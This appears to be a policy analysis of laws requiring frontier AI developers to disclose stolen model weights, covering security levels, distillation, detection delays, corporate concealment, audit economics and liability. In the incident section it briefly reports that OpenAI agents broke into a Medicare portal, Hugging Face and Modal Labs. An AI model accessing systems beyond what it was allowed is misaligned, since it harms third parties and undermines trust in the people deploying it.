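RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 operations a year with budgets of about $10 million, but only a handful of top-priority operations with budgets of about $1 billion. The developer's extra $200,000 in the example is 2% of the smaller budget and 0.02% of the larger. Comparing budgets is only a rough guide, since a cheap defense can defeat an expensive attack. But a state that has already paid for its tools spends much less than these totals on each new target.

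### What developers say about their security in 2026

Frontier developers rarely say which of these levels they meet. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker could only estimate the levels because they weren't public, and mentioned that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that some developers commit to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitments.

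The promises can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at zero for measurable security targets. The developer had promised to make stealing its weights "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The promise applied only once its models showed certain dangerous abilities, and it included no date or test.

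The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 is more specific. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, which it calls ASL-3. It recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. For models of the second kind, Anthropic also promises ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, but it does not commit to SL4.

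Anthropic is holding back because of competition. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its security while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, notes that the previous policy had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. A disclosure duty does little about this problem. It covers every developer above a threshold, but a company that skimps on security faces no consequences under it unless its weights are stolen and it discovers the theft. A law requiring all these developers to meet SL4 would remove the competitive disadvantage of doing so.

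### Could a larger budget stop an intelligence service?

RAND concluded in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and that SL5 was "currently not possible". Developers would probably need help from the national security agencies, and some of the changes, such as redesigning data centers, would take years. A budget increase of a few percent would not pay for any of this. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a first standard for data centers at that level, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach it.

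A strong motive doesn't guarantee protection either. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of the F-35 fighter jet. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone, yet China stole plans for the aircraft.

Some of the experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every class of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the first group is right, a disclosure law that pushed a careless developer from SL2 to SL3 would protect its weights even from states.

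Most potential thieves are not top intelligence services, and ordinary precautions matter a great deal against the rest. The break-in at LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts how thieves could steal AI research ideas, and the experts judged that even the weakest attackers could use exposed passwords, exploit badly configured systems and manipulate staff. A modest budget can close such gaps. The gain would probably be largest at developers that have made no security commitments, and smallest at those that already defend against criminals and worry mainly about states.

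### Distillation

Some competitors can distill a model instead of stealing its weights, by sending it a very large number of questions through its public interface and training their own model on the answers. RAND counts distillation among its 38 methods because its study covers imitation as well as copying. But a duty to disclose unauthorized access to weights wouldn't cover distillation, and securing the weights wouldn't prevent it.

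The NSA, CISA and the FBI described the practice in a joint advisory in September 2026, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly went through cloud providers and resellers that hide the user's identity, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

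Distillation makes stolen weights less valuable to a competitor, which can get much of what it wants for the price of a subscription. It is less useful to a thief who wants an exact copy without safeguards, since the developer can refuse dangerous questions and the distilled model is then never trained on the answers. The remaining demand for stolen weights may therefore come disproportionately from criminals and intelligence services, and intelligence services are the hardest to stop.

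If competitors can imitate a model within months, losing the weights costs the developer less, which may also weaken its motive to protect them. In the spending formula, halving the loss raises the chance of theft by 41%, because the company spends less on prevention. The disclosure duty in the example lowers that chance by only 1.2%.

The agencies advise developers to watch for suspicious accounts, to subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and to share intelligence with one another and with cloud platforms, because each company sees only part of a campaign. Developers already do some of this sharing voluntarily. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it had disrupted illicit distillation, among other misuse, and that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Developers gain from publicizing distillation because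 it shows that others want their models and supports their case for government action. Disclosing weight theft would instead show that a developer's own security had failed, so a legal duty to warn others would probably matter more for theft than for distillation.

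## Estimating whether a theft would be noticed and reported

A disclosure duty affects only thefts that the developer notices and reports. If developers noticed half of all thefts and reported half of those, a quarter would be reported. In the spending example, disclosure added $25 million to a frontier developer's expected loss. If the developer paid that sum only when a theft was reported, disclosure would add about $6 million on average, and the chance of theft would fall by 0.3% instead of 1.2%.

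The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so nobody can directly measure how often such thefts are noticed or reported. The closest evidence is on how long other intrusions go unnoticed and how often companies keep quiet about them.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a Google company, investigates break-ins for the organizations affected. In its 2025 cases, the median time before anyone noticed the intruder was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). The median was 122 days both for espionage groups and for North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. These two groups are the closest match to the state thieves and insiders in RAND's classes.

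In four months (122 days), a thief could copy out a two-terabyte model by sending about 16 gigabytes a day, roughly as much data as two or three hours of high-resolution video. The size of the weights therefore protects them only if the developer limits outgoing traffic or watches it closely.

Some intruders stay much longer. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets attackers back into a network, they stayed an average of 393 days. Attackers install it on network equipment that can't run the usual security software, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so a company that discovered such an intrusion on day 393 would have no record of the first 303 days and might never learn whether the weights were stolen. Mandiant warns that a company in this position may have to assume the worst and disclose it. But if a developer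 had to disclose only when it had evidence of a theft, it could truthfully say that it had found none.

Victims found the first signs of an intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases. Outsiders alerted them in another 34%, and in 14% the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom. A thief who wants to use stolen weights quietly won't announce the theft. Excluding the cases where attackers announced themselves, victims found about 60% of the intrusions and outsiders 40%.

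Even 60% is too high an estimate of a company's chance of noticing an intrusion, because Mandiant sees only the ones that somebody eventually found. If an equal number of intrusions were never found, victims would have noticed only 26% of the total.

Outsiders may also be less likely to notice a theft of weights than a theft of personal data. Home Depot's stolen card numbers went on sale, where a journalist could find them, but a thief can run a stolen model on private computers without selling anything. The two leaks RAND counted, of models from Meta and Mistral, became known because copies appeared on public websites. An intelligence service would have good reason not to publish a model it stole.

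### Companies that keep quiet

Even after a company notices a breach, the public may not hear of it for a long time. BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis*, from the University of New South Wales business school, describes research that found companies disclosed 90% of breaches affecting fewer than 250 people within a year of the breach, but took up to 18 months to disclose a similar share of larger ones. These figures exclude breaches that are still secret.

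Some secret breaches come out later, and researchers can compare them with the ones companies disclosed. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, found that share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered a withheld attack, compared with 0.7% when the company disclosed the attack itself. They concluded that companies underreport attacks and suggested that regulators consider tighter disclosure rules.

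On those averages, a company can expect to lose less by hiding an attack than by disclosing it if the chance of exposure is below about 19% (0.7 divided by 3.6). The comparison is rough because companies probably hide their worst attacks. Disclosing those would have cost more than 0.7%, so hiding them could be the less costly choice even at a higher risk of exposure. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment itself, in which case a company that expected to get caught would do better to disclose the attack.

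A company can also admit a breach but misstate when it found out. Most reporting deadlines run from the day of discovery, and the company supplies that date. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, compared the reported discovery dates of 250 serious incidents from 2010 to 2021 with share sales by company insiders. Sales rose sharply in the ten trading days before the reported discovery and then returned to normal. Insiders made extra sales before the reported date in 24% of the incidents. These sales averaged about $1 million, and the sellers avoided a 4.8% loss over the next 180 days. Comparable companies that had never had an incident showed no similar rise.

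Lin and She infer that some managers already knew of the breach when they sold shares. The suspicious pattern of sales was more common after severe incidents and where the company faced a deadline, and less common where internal controls were strong or lawsuits likely. Some of these sellers may have heard only of odd activity on the network, before anyone had confirmed a breach, so an early sale doesn't prove that the company lied. Ten days of concealment would still be over three times the 72 hours that the FRONTIER Act allows, but much shorter than the four months that an espionage group typically goes unnoticed.

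Surveys of security staff point the same way, though they are weaker evidence. CybersecAsia reports that 48% of respondents in one survey knew of an attack that their organization had not reported to the appropriate outside authorities, and 41% said that staff had kept some attacks from its own leaders. BetaNews' *Concealing cyberattacks risks penalties and harms trust* reports that the security company Bitdefender found 70% of British security chiefs had felt pressure to conceal incidents. One hidden attack is enough for a respondent to answer yes, so the figures don't measure what share of attacks stays hidden.

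### How the AI incidents came out

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where staff discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The public first learned of the breach in July 2024, from The New York Times. According to the newspaper, OpenAI's executives told employees and the board in April 2023 but chose not to tell the public or the FBI because they believed the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

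Breach notification laws gave OpenAI no reason to report the breach, since they cover personal data. The FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't have either, because it covers weights and not design ideas. The breach stayed secret for more than a year even though the whole staff had heard about it. That is a long delay in warning other developers, but the story did get out, and a company that hides a theft has to rely on its employees to keep quiet.

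The press also broke the news that unauthorized people had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg reported this in April 2026, and Anthropic said it was investigating access through an outside vendor. These people used the model but did not take its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

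In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Because the intruder was OpenAI's own system, OpenAI probably had the best records of the breach, and the victim relied on OpenAI to report it. The three-month gap could mean that OpenAI was slow to notice the breach, slow to report it, or both.

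Disclosure was much faster after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion within days. But neither company named a second victim, the cloud company Modal Labs, in its account. Reuters was the first to identify it, according to Fortune (2026).

Of these cases, only the two break-ins at Fireworks in October 2026 involved weights. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the company's first public notice, on October 9, mentioned no sign that the intruders had reached account or model data, but that its update a month later listed incomplete model weights.

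Accounts differ on which of the two Fireworks AI break-ins exposed the models. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, states that the first exposed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". By that account, Fireworks noticed the intruders at once but took about a month to establish and announce that they had reached models. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, places the datasets and other AI data in the second break-in. Either way, noticing the intruders and learning what they took were separate steps, and a duty to report stolen weights depends on the second, slower step.

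Customers had to wait too. Notion, which makes workplace software, says Fireworks told it on November 2 of an incident and on November 6 that customer data might have been accessed. Another customer, Uber, had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the attacker entered it with Fireworks' own valid credentials and read driver's license data without setting off Uber's alerts. Monitoring tools have trouble detecting this kind of theft because a thief with a real login looks like an ordinary user.

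Fireworks had a commercial reason to say little, since it was discussing new investment at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion. But it held other companies' secrets, and those companies had to cancel their credentials and warn their own customers. A frontier developer that loses only its own weights does not need to tell customers, so it could more easily keep the theft quiet.

The criminals behind the first Fireworks break-in wanted logins that would let them run AI models at someone else's expense. Greig cites Mandiant cases in which this kind of theft added more than $100,000 to a victim's cloud bill in one day, a charge the victim would eventually notice. Stolen weights would not add to the victim's bill, because they would run on the thief's own computers.

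None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a frontier developer's own weights, but such a theft could have happened without becoming public. If each theft had a one-in-four chance of becoming public, two thefts would both stay secret 56% of the time, and five would all stay secret 24% of the time.

### When looking for thieves stops paying

A reporting duty can also make a theft less likely to be discovered, because it makes finding one more expensive for the developer. Suppose a thief will copy a developer's weights this year. The developer has a 30% chance of noticing with its present tools, and could raise that to 70% by spending $30 million on better monitoring. Noticing the theft is worth $100 million to the developer, because it can then fix the vulnerability and stop the thief from taking the next model too. The better monitoring therefore has an expected benefit of $40 million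 (40% of $100 million), for a net gain of $10 million.

Now suppose that each theft the developer notices also brings $30 million in reporting costs, such as lawyers, investigators and bad publicity. Noticing a theft is then worth only $70 million, so the extra 40% chance of noticing one is worth $28 million. That is $2 million less than monitoring costs, so a developer that cares only about money won't buy it.

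Fining developers for thefts they should have known about can make better monitoring profitable. If a regulator fines the developer $50 million in 20% of undetected cases, each undetected theft costs the developer $10 million on average. Better monitoring avoids 40% of that, or $4 million, so its $2 million loss becomes a $2 million gain. The table shows the developer's average result in each case, in millions of dollars.

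| Rule | Present tools | Better monitoring | Gain from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting duty | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| Duty that costs $30 million per detected theft | 21 | 19 | −2 |
| Same duty, with a $50 million fine in 20% of undetected cases | 14 | 16 | +2 |

Making reports cheaper would also work. In this example, monitoring pays for itself without any fine as long as a report costs less than $25 million. The legal protections for reports in Moran's bill would help lower that cost.

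The example favors monitoring because it assumes that a theft is certain. If the chance were 50%, better monitoring would lose the developer $10 million even without a reporting duty. Developers do buy monitoring, presumably because it also catches lesser intrusions and careless employees, and those benefits don't depend on the law. Mandiant's clients found 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% in 2024, which gives no sign that companies in general are choosing not to look. But most of those companies were protecting data that outsiders might have traced back to them anyway, so a developer worried only about someone secretly copying its weights has more to gain from not knowing.

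### An audit can't easily tell hiding from ignorance

The fine in the table can be imposed only if someone discovers a theft that the developer didn't report. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models two companies that must report breaches to a government office but would rather not. Each company first chooses how much to spend on security. If it then suffers a breach, it has an 80% chance of noticing and, if it does, decides whether to report it. The office audits some of the companies that reported nothing and fines any that it finds had a breach.

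Call the cost of reporting R, the fine F and the chance of an audit a. A company that reports pays R for certain. A company that stays silent pays nothing unless an audit exposes the breach, in which case it pays both the reporting cost and the fine. It will report only if

R ≤ a(R + F), which means a ≥ R/(R + F).

Without audits, no company reports, however large the fine. If reporting costs $30 million and the fine is $50 million, the audit rate has to be at least 30/80, or 37.5%. The 20% rate in the monitoring example is too low, because staying silent would have an expected cost of 20% of the combined $80 million, or $16 million, against $30 million for reporting. The developer in that example would have a reason to look for thefts but also a reason not to report them.

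An auditor who discovers an unreported breach can't easily tell whether the company hid it or never noticed it, so in the model both kinds of company pay the same amount. This removes the advantage of not noticing a theft, though it is harsh on a company that made an honest effort and missed a skilled thief. At an audit rate of 37.5%, an unnoticed theft costs the developer $30 million on average, the same as a reported one, so monitoring is worth $10 million, as it was before the law.

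Laube and Böhme were pessimistic about such audits because of the number of companies involved. If the reporting cost equals the fine, the office has to audit half of the companies. Germany had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012, so it would have needed over 40,000 audits. Audits of frontier AI developers are far more manageable, since a rate of 37.5% among eight developers means three audits.

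In the model, audits find every breach, but a real auditor who arrives after the logs have expired may find nothing. If audits found only half of the thefts, the office would have to audit 75% of developers, or six of the eight.

A larger fine reduces the number of audits needed to make reporting a theft cheaper than hiding it. Under the FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $1 million a day, a developer that hid a theft for a year could owe $365 million, so an audit rate of about 8% would be enough. However, monitoring would still be a net loss for developers, because the fine wouldn't apply to thefts they never noticed unless Congress adopted Trahan's constructive-knowledge revision. By reading internal messages or talking to employees, investigators could also do better than the model allows at distinguishing companies that hid a theft from those that never noticed one. For instance, OpenAI's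 whole staff knew about its 2023 breach.

Laube and Böhme found that mandatory reporting benefits society only if reporting costs little, companies are good at noticing breaches, and a breach at one company endangers others. The office that receives the reports also has to turn them into helpful warnings, which Laube and Böhme called an assumption without empirical support. Frontier developers probably meet the condition about shared danger. But the evidence on espionage groups suggests that developers would notice far fewer than 80% of thefts by the most capable groups. Laube and Böhme took the 80% figure from a 1999 test of intrusion detection systems and called it optimistic.

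The 80% is also fixed in the model, so a company can't choose to put less effort into detecting breaches. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, a second article by Laube and Böhme, lets companies divide their security spending between preventing breaches and detecting them. It assumes that the office audits every company that doesn't report. Without a reporting duty, a company in their example spends 1.3% of its budget on prevention and 15.1% on detection. With a duty and a fine equal to 1% of the budget, it spends 15.5% on prevention and 0.9% on detection. Reporting roughly doubles the cost of a breach that the company detects, so the company does more to prevent breaches.

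That would be good news for weights, because prevention matters most. But the size of the shift depends on constants that Laube and Böhme picked partly by judgment. For example, they assume that an undetected breach costs a company half of its annual budget. Their assumption of universal audits is also far from anything in current AI laws or bills.

In this version, raising the fine doesn't increase spending on prevention. With moderately useful warnings from the office, raising it from 1% to 5% of the budget increases spending on detection from about 0.8% to 2.1%. A fine for thefts that a developer should have noticed would therefore mostly improve detection. Detection can stop a theft of weights only if it happens before the whole file has left, and against an espionage group that may require a system that notices 16 gigabytes leaving per day.

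## Counting what goes to lawyers, auditors and insurers

In the spending example, disclosure raised a frontier developer's expected loss from a theft by $25 million. That money might go to an injured person, a law firm or a government. Critics who say that breach laws mainly shift liability can mean three things. The company may have to pay for the harm its breach does to other people. It may spend money on legal protection that it could have spent on security. Or it may notify people and then leave them to deal with the problem.

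Liability is meant to make a company pay for harm to others, so that it has a reason to prevent losses it wouldn't otherwise bear. If courts made the developer pay a tenth of $9 billion in public harm, its loss from a theft would rise from $1 billion to $1.9 billion. By the same spending formula, the chance of theft would fall by about 27%.

The complaint is stronger against legal spending, but even a wasteful cost can encourage better security. A developer that expects to pay lawyers $25 million after a theft has as much reason to prevent one as a developer that expects to pay victims $25 million. An annual cost that companies pay whether or not anyone breaks in encourages better security only if better-protected companies pay less.

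### What companies pay without a breach

Audit fees are one such yearly cost. *Mandatory Disclosure of Negative Events and Auditor Behavior* (Guo and Fluharty, 2024) is a difference-in-differences analysis of how state breach laws affected listed US companies, with 23,043 yearly observations from 2002 to 2017. After a company's home state adopted a law, its audit fee rose by about 6%, or $126,000 on an average fee of $2.1 million. The increase was similar among companies that had not suffered a cyber incident. Only companies in industries with high cyber risk paid more.

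The extra money might have paid for more audit work, which could help security because auditors check a company's IT controls. But Guo and Fluharty found no change in five measures of audit quality and effort, including how often companies had to correct their accounts and how long the auditor took to report. They concluded that auditors were mostly charging for risk, since a client's public breach can damage the auditor's reputation too.

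But all five measures concern financial reporting, and they could stay the same even if an auditor tested access controls more thoroughly. Auditors may have contributed to the improvement in IT controls that the *MIS Quarterly* article found. The fee also rose less at companies whose boards had a risk, compliance or technology committee, so carefully managed companies in effect got a discount.

Companies paid the $126,000 without having a breach, and it is about twice the value of the extra hiring that Bana and colleagues found at the average company after one. The sum would be trivial for a frontier developer, however, and auditors would have less to fear under a duty to report in confidence.

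*Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* (Boasiako and Keefe, 2021) found that companies also increased their cash holdings after a breach law, by an amount equal to 0.76% of total assets or 3.8% of the average company's cash. A company with $1 billion in assets would hold another $7.6 million, which could pay for a breach but wouldn't prevent one. The increase came from small companies, young companies and those that paid no dividends, presumably because they can't easily borrow in a crisis. Companies that had a breach held even more cash, raised less money from lenders and investors, and cut their investment in equipment and acquisitions.

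Some companies prepared for bad publicity by improving their reputations. *Data Breach Disclosure Laws and Social Responsibility Initiatives* measures this with ratings of companies' conduct in areas such as the environment, diversity and treatment of employees. After a breach law, the ratings of companies with high cyber risk rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation more than those of other companies. High ratings worked somewhat like insurance, because the share prices of highly rated companies fell less when a breach became public.

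In the same study, companies became 1.6 percentage points more likely to have an IT officer, compared with an average of 9%, but their measured cyber risk did not change. This is weak evidence that the officers achieved nothing, because the measure compares the risk warnings in a company's annual report with those of companies that had suffered breaches. A company could secure its servers without changing its warnings.

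Investors may have gained from breach disclosure laws. Song's (2026) master's thesis, *The Effect of Data Breach Disclosure Laws on Analysts’ Forecasts*, found that analysts predicted companies' earnings more accurately after the laws and disagreed with one another less. Guo and Fluharty cite research by Ashraf and Sunder in which shareholders accepted a lower return from companies under the laws, which suggests that the laws did not merely add risk.

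### Lawsuits and settlements

In a study of breach litigation, Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti found that the odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher when people had lost money because of the breach. If 4% of breaches without such losses ended in court, about 13% of breaches with them would. Companies that faced a certified class action or a claim of financial loss were 30% more likely to settle. About half of the known federal suits between 2000 and 2011 settled, according to Boasiako and Keefe. Liability therefore followed actual harm to some extent, as its defenders would hope.

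The amounts can be large for the company and tiny for each victim. Equifax set up a fund of $380.5 million for its 2017 breach, which affected 147 million people, or about $2.60 each. The court awarded $77.5 million of the fund to the lawyers who had sued on the victims' behalf. This left less for the victims without changing how strongly the settlement would deter Equifax.

The odds of a lawsuit were six times lower when the company offered free credit monitoring. Companies that make the offer may handle breaches better in other ways. But if the offer itself prevents suits, it is cheap protection, because few people may accept it, as few did at ChoicePoint.

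### Lawyers who run the investigation

The fear of lawsuits also affects who hires the investigators after a breach. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed 69 people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. They describe a common arrangement in which a lawyer, instead of the company, hires the security firm. An opponent in court can't obtain communications with a consultant who helps a lawyer give legal advice, and the law gives similar protection to documents prepared because a lawsuit is expected. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

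Courts don't always accept this arrangement. Alston & Bird (2021), a law firm, describes a ruling that required another law firm, Clark Hill, to hand over an outside investigator's report on its own breach. Clark Hill's lawyers had directed the work, but the court found that the firm had wanted the investigator's security expertise rather than help with legal advice.

A company can avoid handing over a report by not having one written. None of the 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half usually told them not to. Lawyers also frequently told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited who inside the company could see the findings, and chose security firms that didn't know the company's network well. Following this advice protects a company in court but makes it harder to learn how to prevent the next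 breach.

Insurers often pay for the response to a breach and keep lists of approved lawyers. But lawyers often refuse to give insurers written findings, because sharing them might forfeit the findings' legal protection. An insurer that doesn't learn which defenses failed can't easily charge careless companies more, so its premiums do less to encourage security. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) drew on 69 expert interviews and found that insurers and lawyers increasingly influence the technical staff who respond to breaches.

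These interviews can't establish how common each practice is. The lawyers most likely to forbid a report handled many breaches and got much of their work from insurers, whereas a frontier developer would probably hire a large firm that knew the company well. Even with insurance, the developer would bear most of the cost of losing its weights, because companies can't readily insure the lost value of their intellectual property, as Boasiako and Keefe note.

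Even so, missing reports would be especially harmful after a theft of weights, because other developers might never learn how the thief got in. Moran's bill would protect only the developer's report to the government, so the developer's lawyers would still have a reason to keep the investigator from putting findings in writing.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the records of a breach investigation whether or not a lawyer is involved, while requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence. Federal law already does a little of this for critical infrastructure. Under a 2022 act, a company doesn't lose the legal protection of its documents by reporting an incident to the government.

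### Handing over the problem

Cate complained that breach notices shift the burden to the victims, and some evidence supports this. Boasiako and Keefe cite a 2018 study by Mikhed and Vogan, who found that breach victims bought more fraud protection and froze their credit files more often, but did not switch lenders much. Shifting the burden can still be useful, because only the victim can freeze the credit file.

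After a theft of weights, the developer would usually report it to a government office, which couldn't make the stolen file unusable either. If a criminal later used the file, the developer could point to its prompt report and ask why the government hadn't acted. That might protect the developer politically even if it didn't help in court. Moran's bill makes this more likely, because officials would learn of the danger from a report they couldn't use to regulate or fine the developer for poor security.

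### Who could sue over stolen weights

California's breach notification law lets injured customers sue. The state's AI law, SB 53, leaves penalties to the Attorney General, and New York's RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue over a violation. Fines under these two AI laws and the two federal bills would go to governments, not to people harmed by a theft of model weights.

Victims could still bring an ordinary negligence suit, but they would first have to learn of the theft, which the developer may have reported only in confidence. They would then have to trace their injury to the stolen model and persuade a court to hold the developer responsible for someone else's crime. So these laws are least likely to create the useful kind of liability, in which the developer pays for harm to outsiders.

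Business partners could sue the developer more easily. A customer whose confidential documents were stolen along with the weights could sue under its contract, as could a company that had paid for exclusive access to the model. The developer might itself sue a cloud supplier or contractor if the thief had entered through one.

Government fines could fill part of the gap. The table shows the maximum fines for a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue that would lose $1 billion from a theft. The fines under the state laws assume that someone was later injured, because the developer would otherwise have had nothing to report. The fines under the two bills assume that the developer reported 30 days late.

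| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Share of the loss from theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| New York RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 0.3% |
| FRONTIER Act | $30 million | 0.15% | 3% |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | $60 million | 0.3% | 6% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 60% |

California's maximum fine is about 1.3% of the $78 million OpenAI reportedly spent to train GPT-4. Only the European fine is comparable to the value of the weights.

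### Investors' claims

Shareholders are the private plaintiffs with the clearest claim. Google's parent and Meta are already listed, and other developers will be exposed to the same lawsuits once they sell shares to the public. A company that sells shares to the public is liable for material misstatements in its prospectus, even if it didn't mean to mislead buyers. Shareholders who sue over later statements must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. A developer that promised strong protection for its weights and then lost them could face either kind of claim.

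These suits make theft more expensive for the company, but the compensation doesn't reduce the externality. Investors would recover what they lost when the share price fell, and nobody would be paid for the harm the thief did with the model. The money would come from the company's insurer or from the company itself, and therefore partly from its current shareholders.

The developer can also reduce this risk by promising less, without changing its security. Haapamäki and Sihvonen, in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, studied 3,440 descriptions of cybersecurity management that US companies had to include in their annual reports from 2024 under the SEC's new rules. The length and specificity of the descriptions varied with the company's size, its exposure to lawsuits and what similar companies wrote, among other things. Earlier incidents at the company made no difference, and investors and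 analysts barely reacted to the descriptions. Haapamäki and Sihvonen add that a company may have good reason to be vague, since attackers can read its filings too.

### What companies have told the SEC

The SEC's rule on cyber incidents has produced few reports. By November 12, 2025, nearly two years after the rule took effect, 36 companies had made 54 filings under Item 1.05, the part of the 8-K form for material incidents, according to *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025).

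Companies use Item 8.01, a catch-all for news they choose to report, more often than Item 1.05. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) classifies filings by their content and identifies 309 about cyber incidents from before and after the rule, of which 48 used Item 1.05. About two thirds of the cyber filings made since the rule took effect used other items. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) reports a similar pattern from a tracker that the law firm Debevoise published in May 2026, in which 29 companies used Item 1.05 and 50 used Item 8.01. Most incidents that companies first reported voluntarily were never found to be material.

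The SEC itself caused part of this shift. The first companies to file under Item 1.05 often hedged on whether their incident was material or said that it wasn't, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025). In May 2024 a senior SEC official asked companies to reserve Item 1.05 for incidents they had judged material.

The filings also contain little detail. The law firm Paul Hastings examined 75 disclosures by 48 companies from the rule's first ten months and found that fewer than 10% described a material impact, according to IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025). The number of disclosed incidents had risen by 60%. Michelle Reed, a lead author of the report, told IT Brew that companies were trying to avoid SEC claims that they had failed to disclose something. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) likewise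 found that companies filed quickly but gave minimal detail.

Reed's explanation fits the idea that companies disclose to protect themselves legally. A prompt but vague filing makes it harder to accuse a company of hiding a breach, and it gives plaintiffs little to use. Some of the vagueness may be innocent, because a company may have to file before it knows what the intruder took.

A listed AI developer could do much the same after a theft of weights. If it judged the theft immaterial, it could file nothing, or report under Item 8.01 that an intruder had reached some research files. Investors couldn't tell from that notice whether the company had lost the weights of its most valuable model.

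## Working out whether any effect could be measured

Even if developers reported every theft of weights promptly and in full, there would be too few thefts to show whether a disclosure law had reduced them, and no developers outside the law to compare with. Economists studying the personal-data laws had 50 states, about a quarter of a million identity theft complaints a year and more than a decade of staggered adoption dates. Their evidence on breaches still fits anything from no change to a fall of about a quarter.

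### No developers left for comparison

Murciano-Goroff could compare a Californian florist with one in Ohio because the Ohio florist had hardly any Californian customers. No frontier developer has such a local customer base. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national standard, since developers offer their models nationwide. California's law took effect a year before the other two will, but all three apply to the same few companies, so the gap doesn't provide a group of uncovered developers for comparison. A federal law wouldn't provide one either, because it would cover them all on the same day.

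Companies outside the disclosure rules make poor comparisons. Developers that train below the 10^26 threshold have weights that are less valuable to thieves. In Europe, Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, but one company is too small a comparison group.

That leaves comparing the years before and after a law, but the threat will change over that time. If a law cut each attempt's chance of success by a quarter while the number of attempts doubled, thefts would rise by half, and the law would look like a failure.

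A regulator could create a comparison group by applying the law first to four of eight developers, chosen by lot. There are 70 ways to choose four developers from eight. If the law had no effect, the chosen four would all be more secure than the other four in about one draw in 70, and all less secure just as often. The chance of one or the other is 2.9%, which is within the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. With any less complete separation between the groups, the chance would exceed 5%, so even a good experiment could detect only a very consistent effect.

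### How many thefts a test would need

If eight developers each face a 5% chance of theft a year, the expected total is 0.4 thefts a year. Eight is a reasonable number because the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, covers nine leading companies in its regular risk assessments, according to KQED. The 5% is an assumption, because nobody knows the real rate.

At that rate, the chance that none of the eight loses its weights in a given year is 0.95 to the eighth power, or 66%. About two years in three would therefore pass without a theft even if a new law had no effect.

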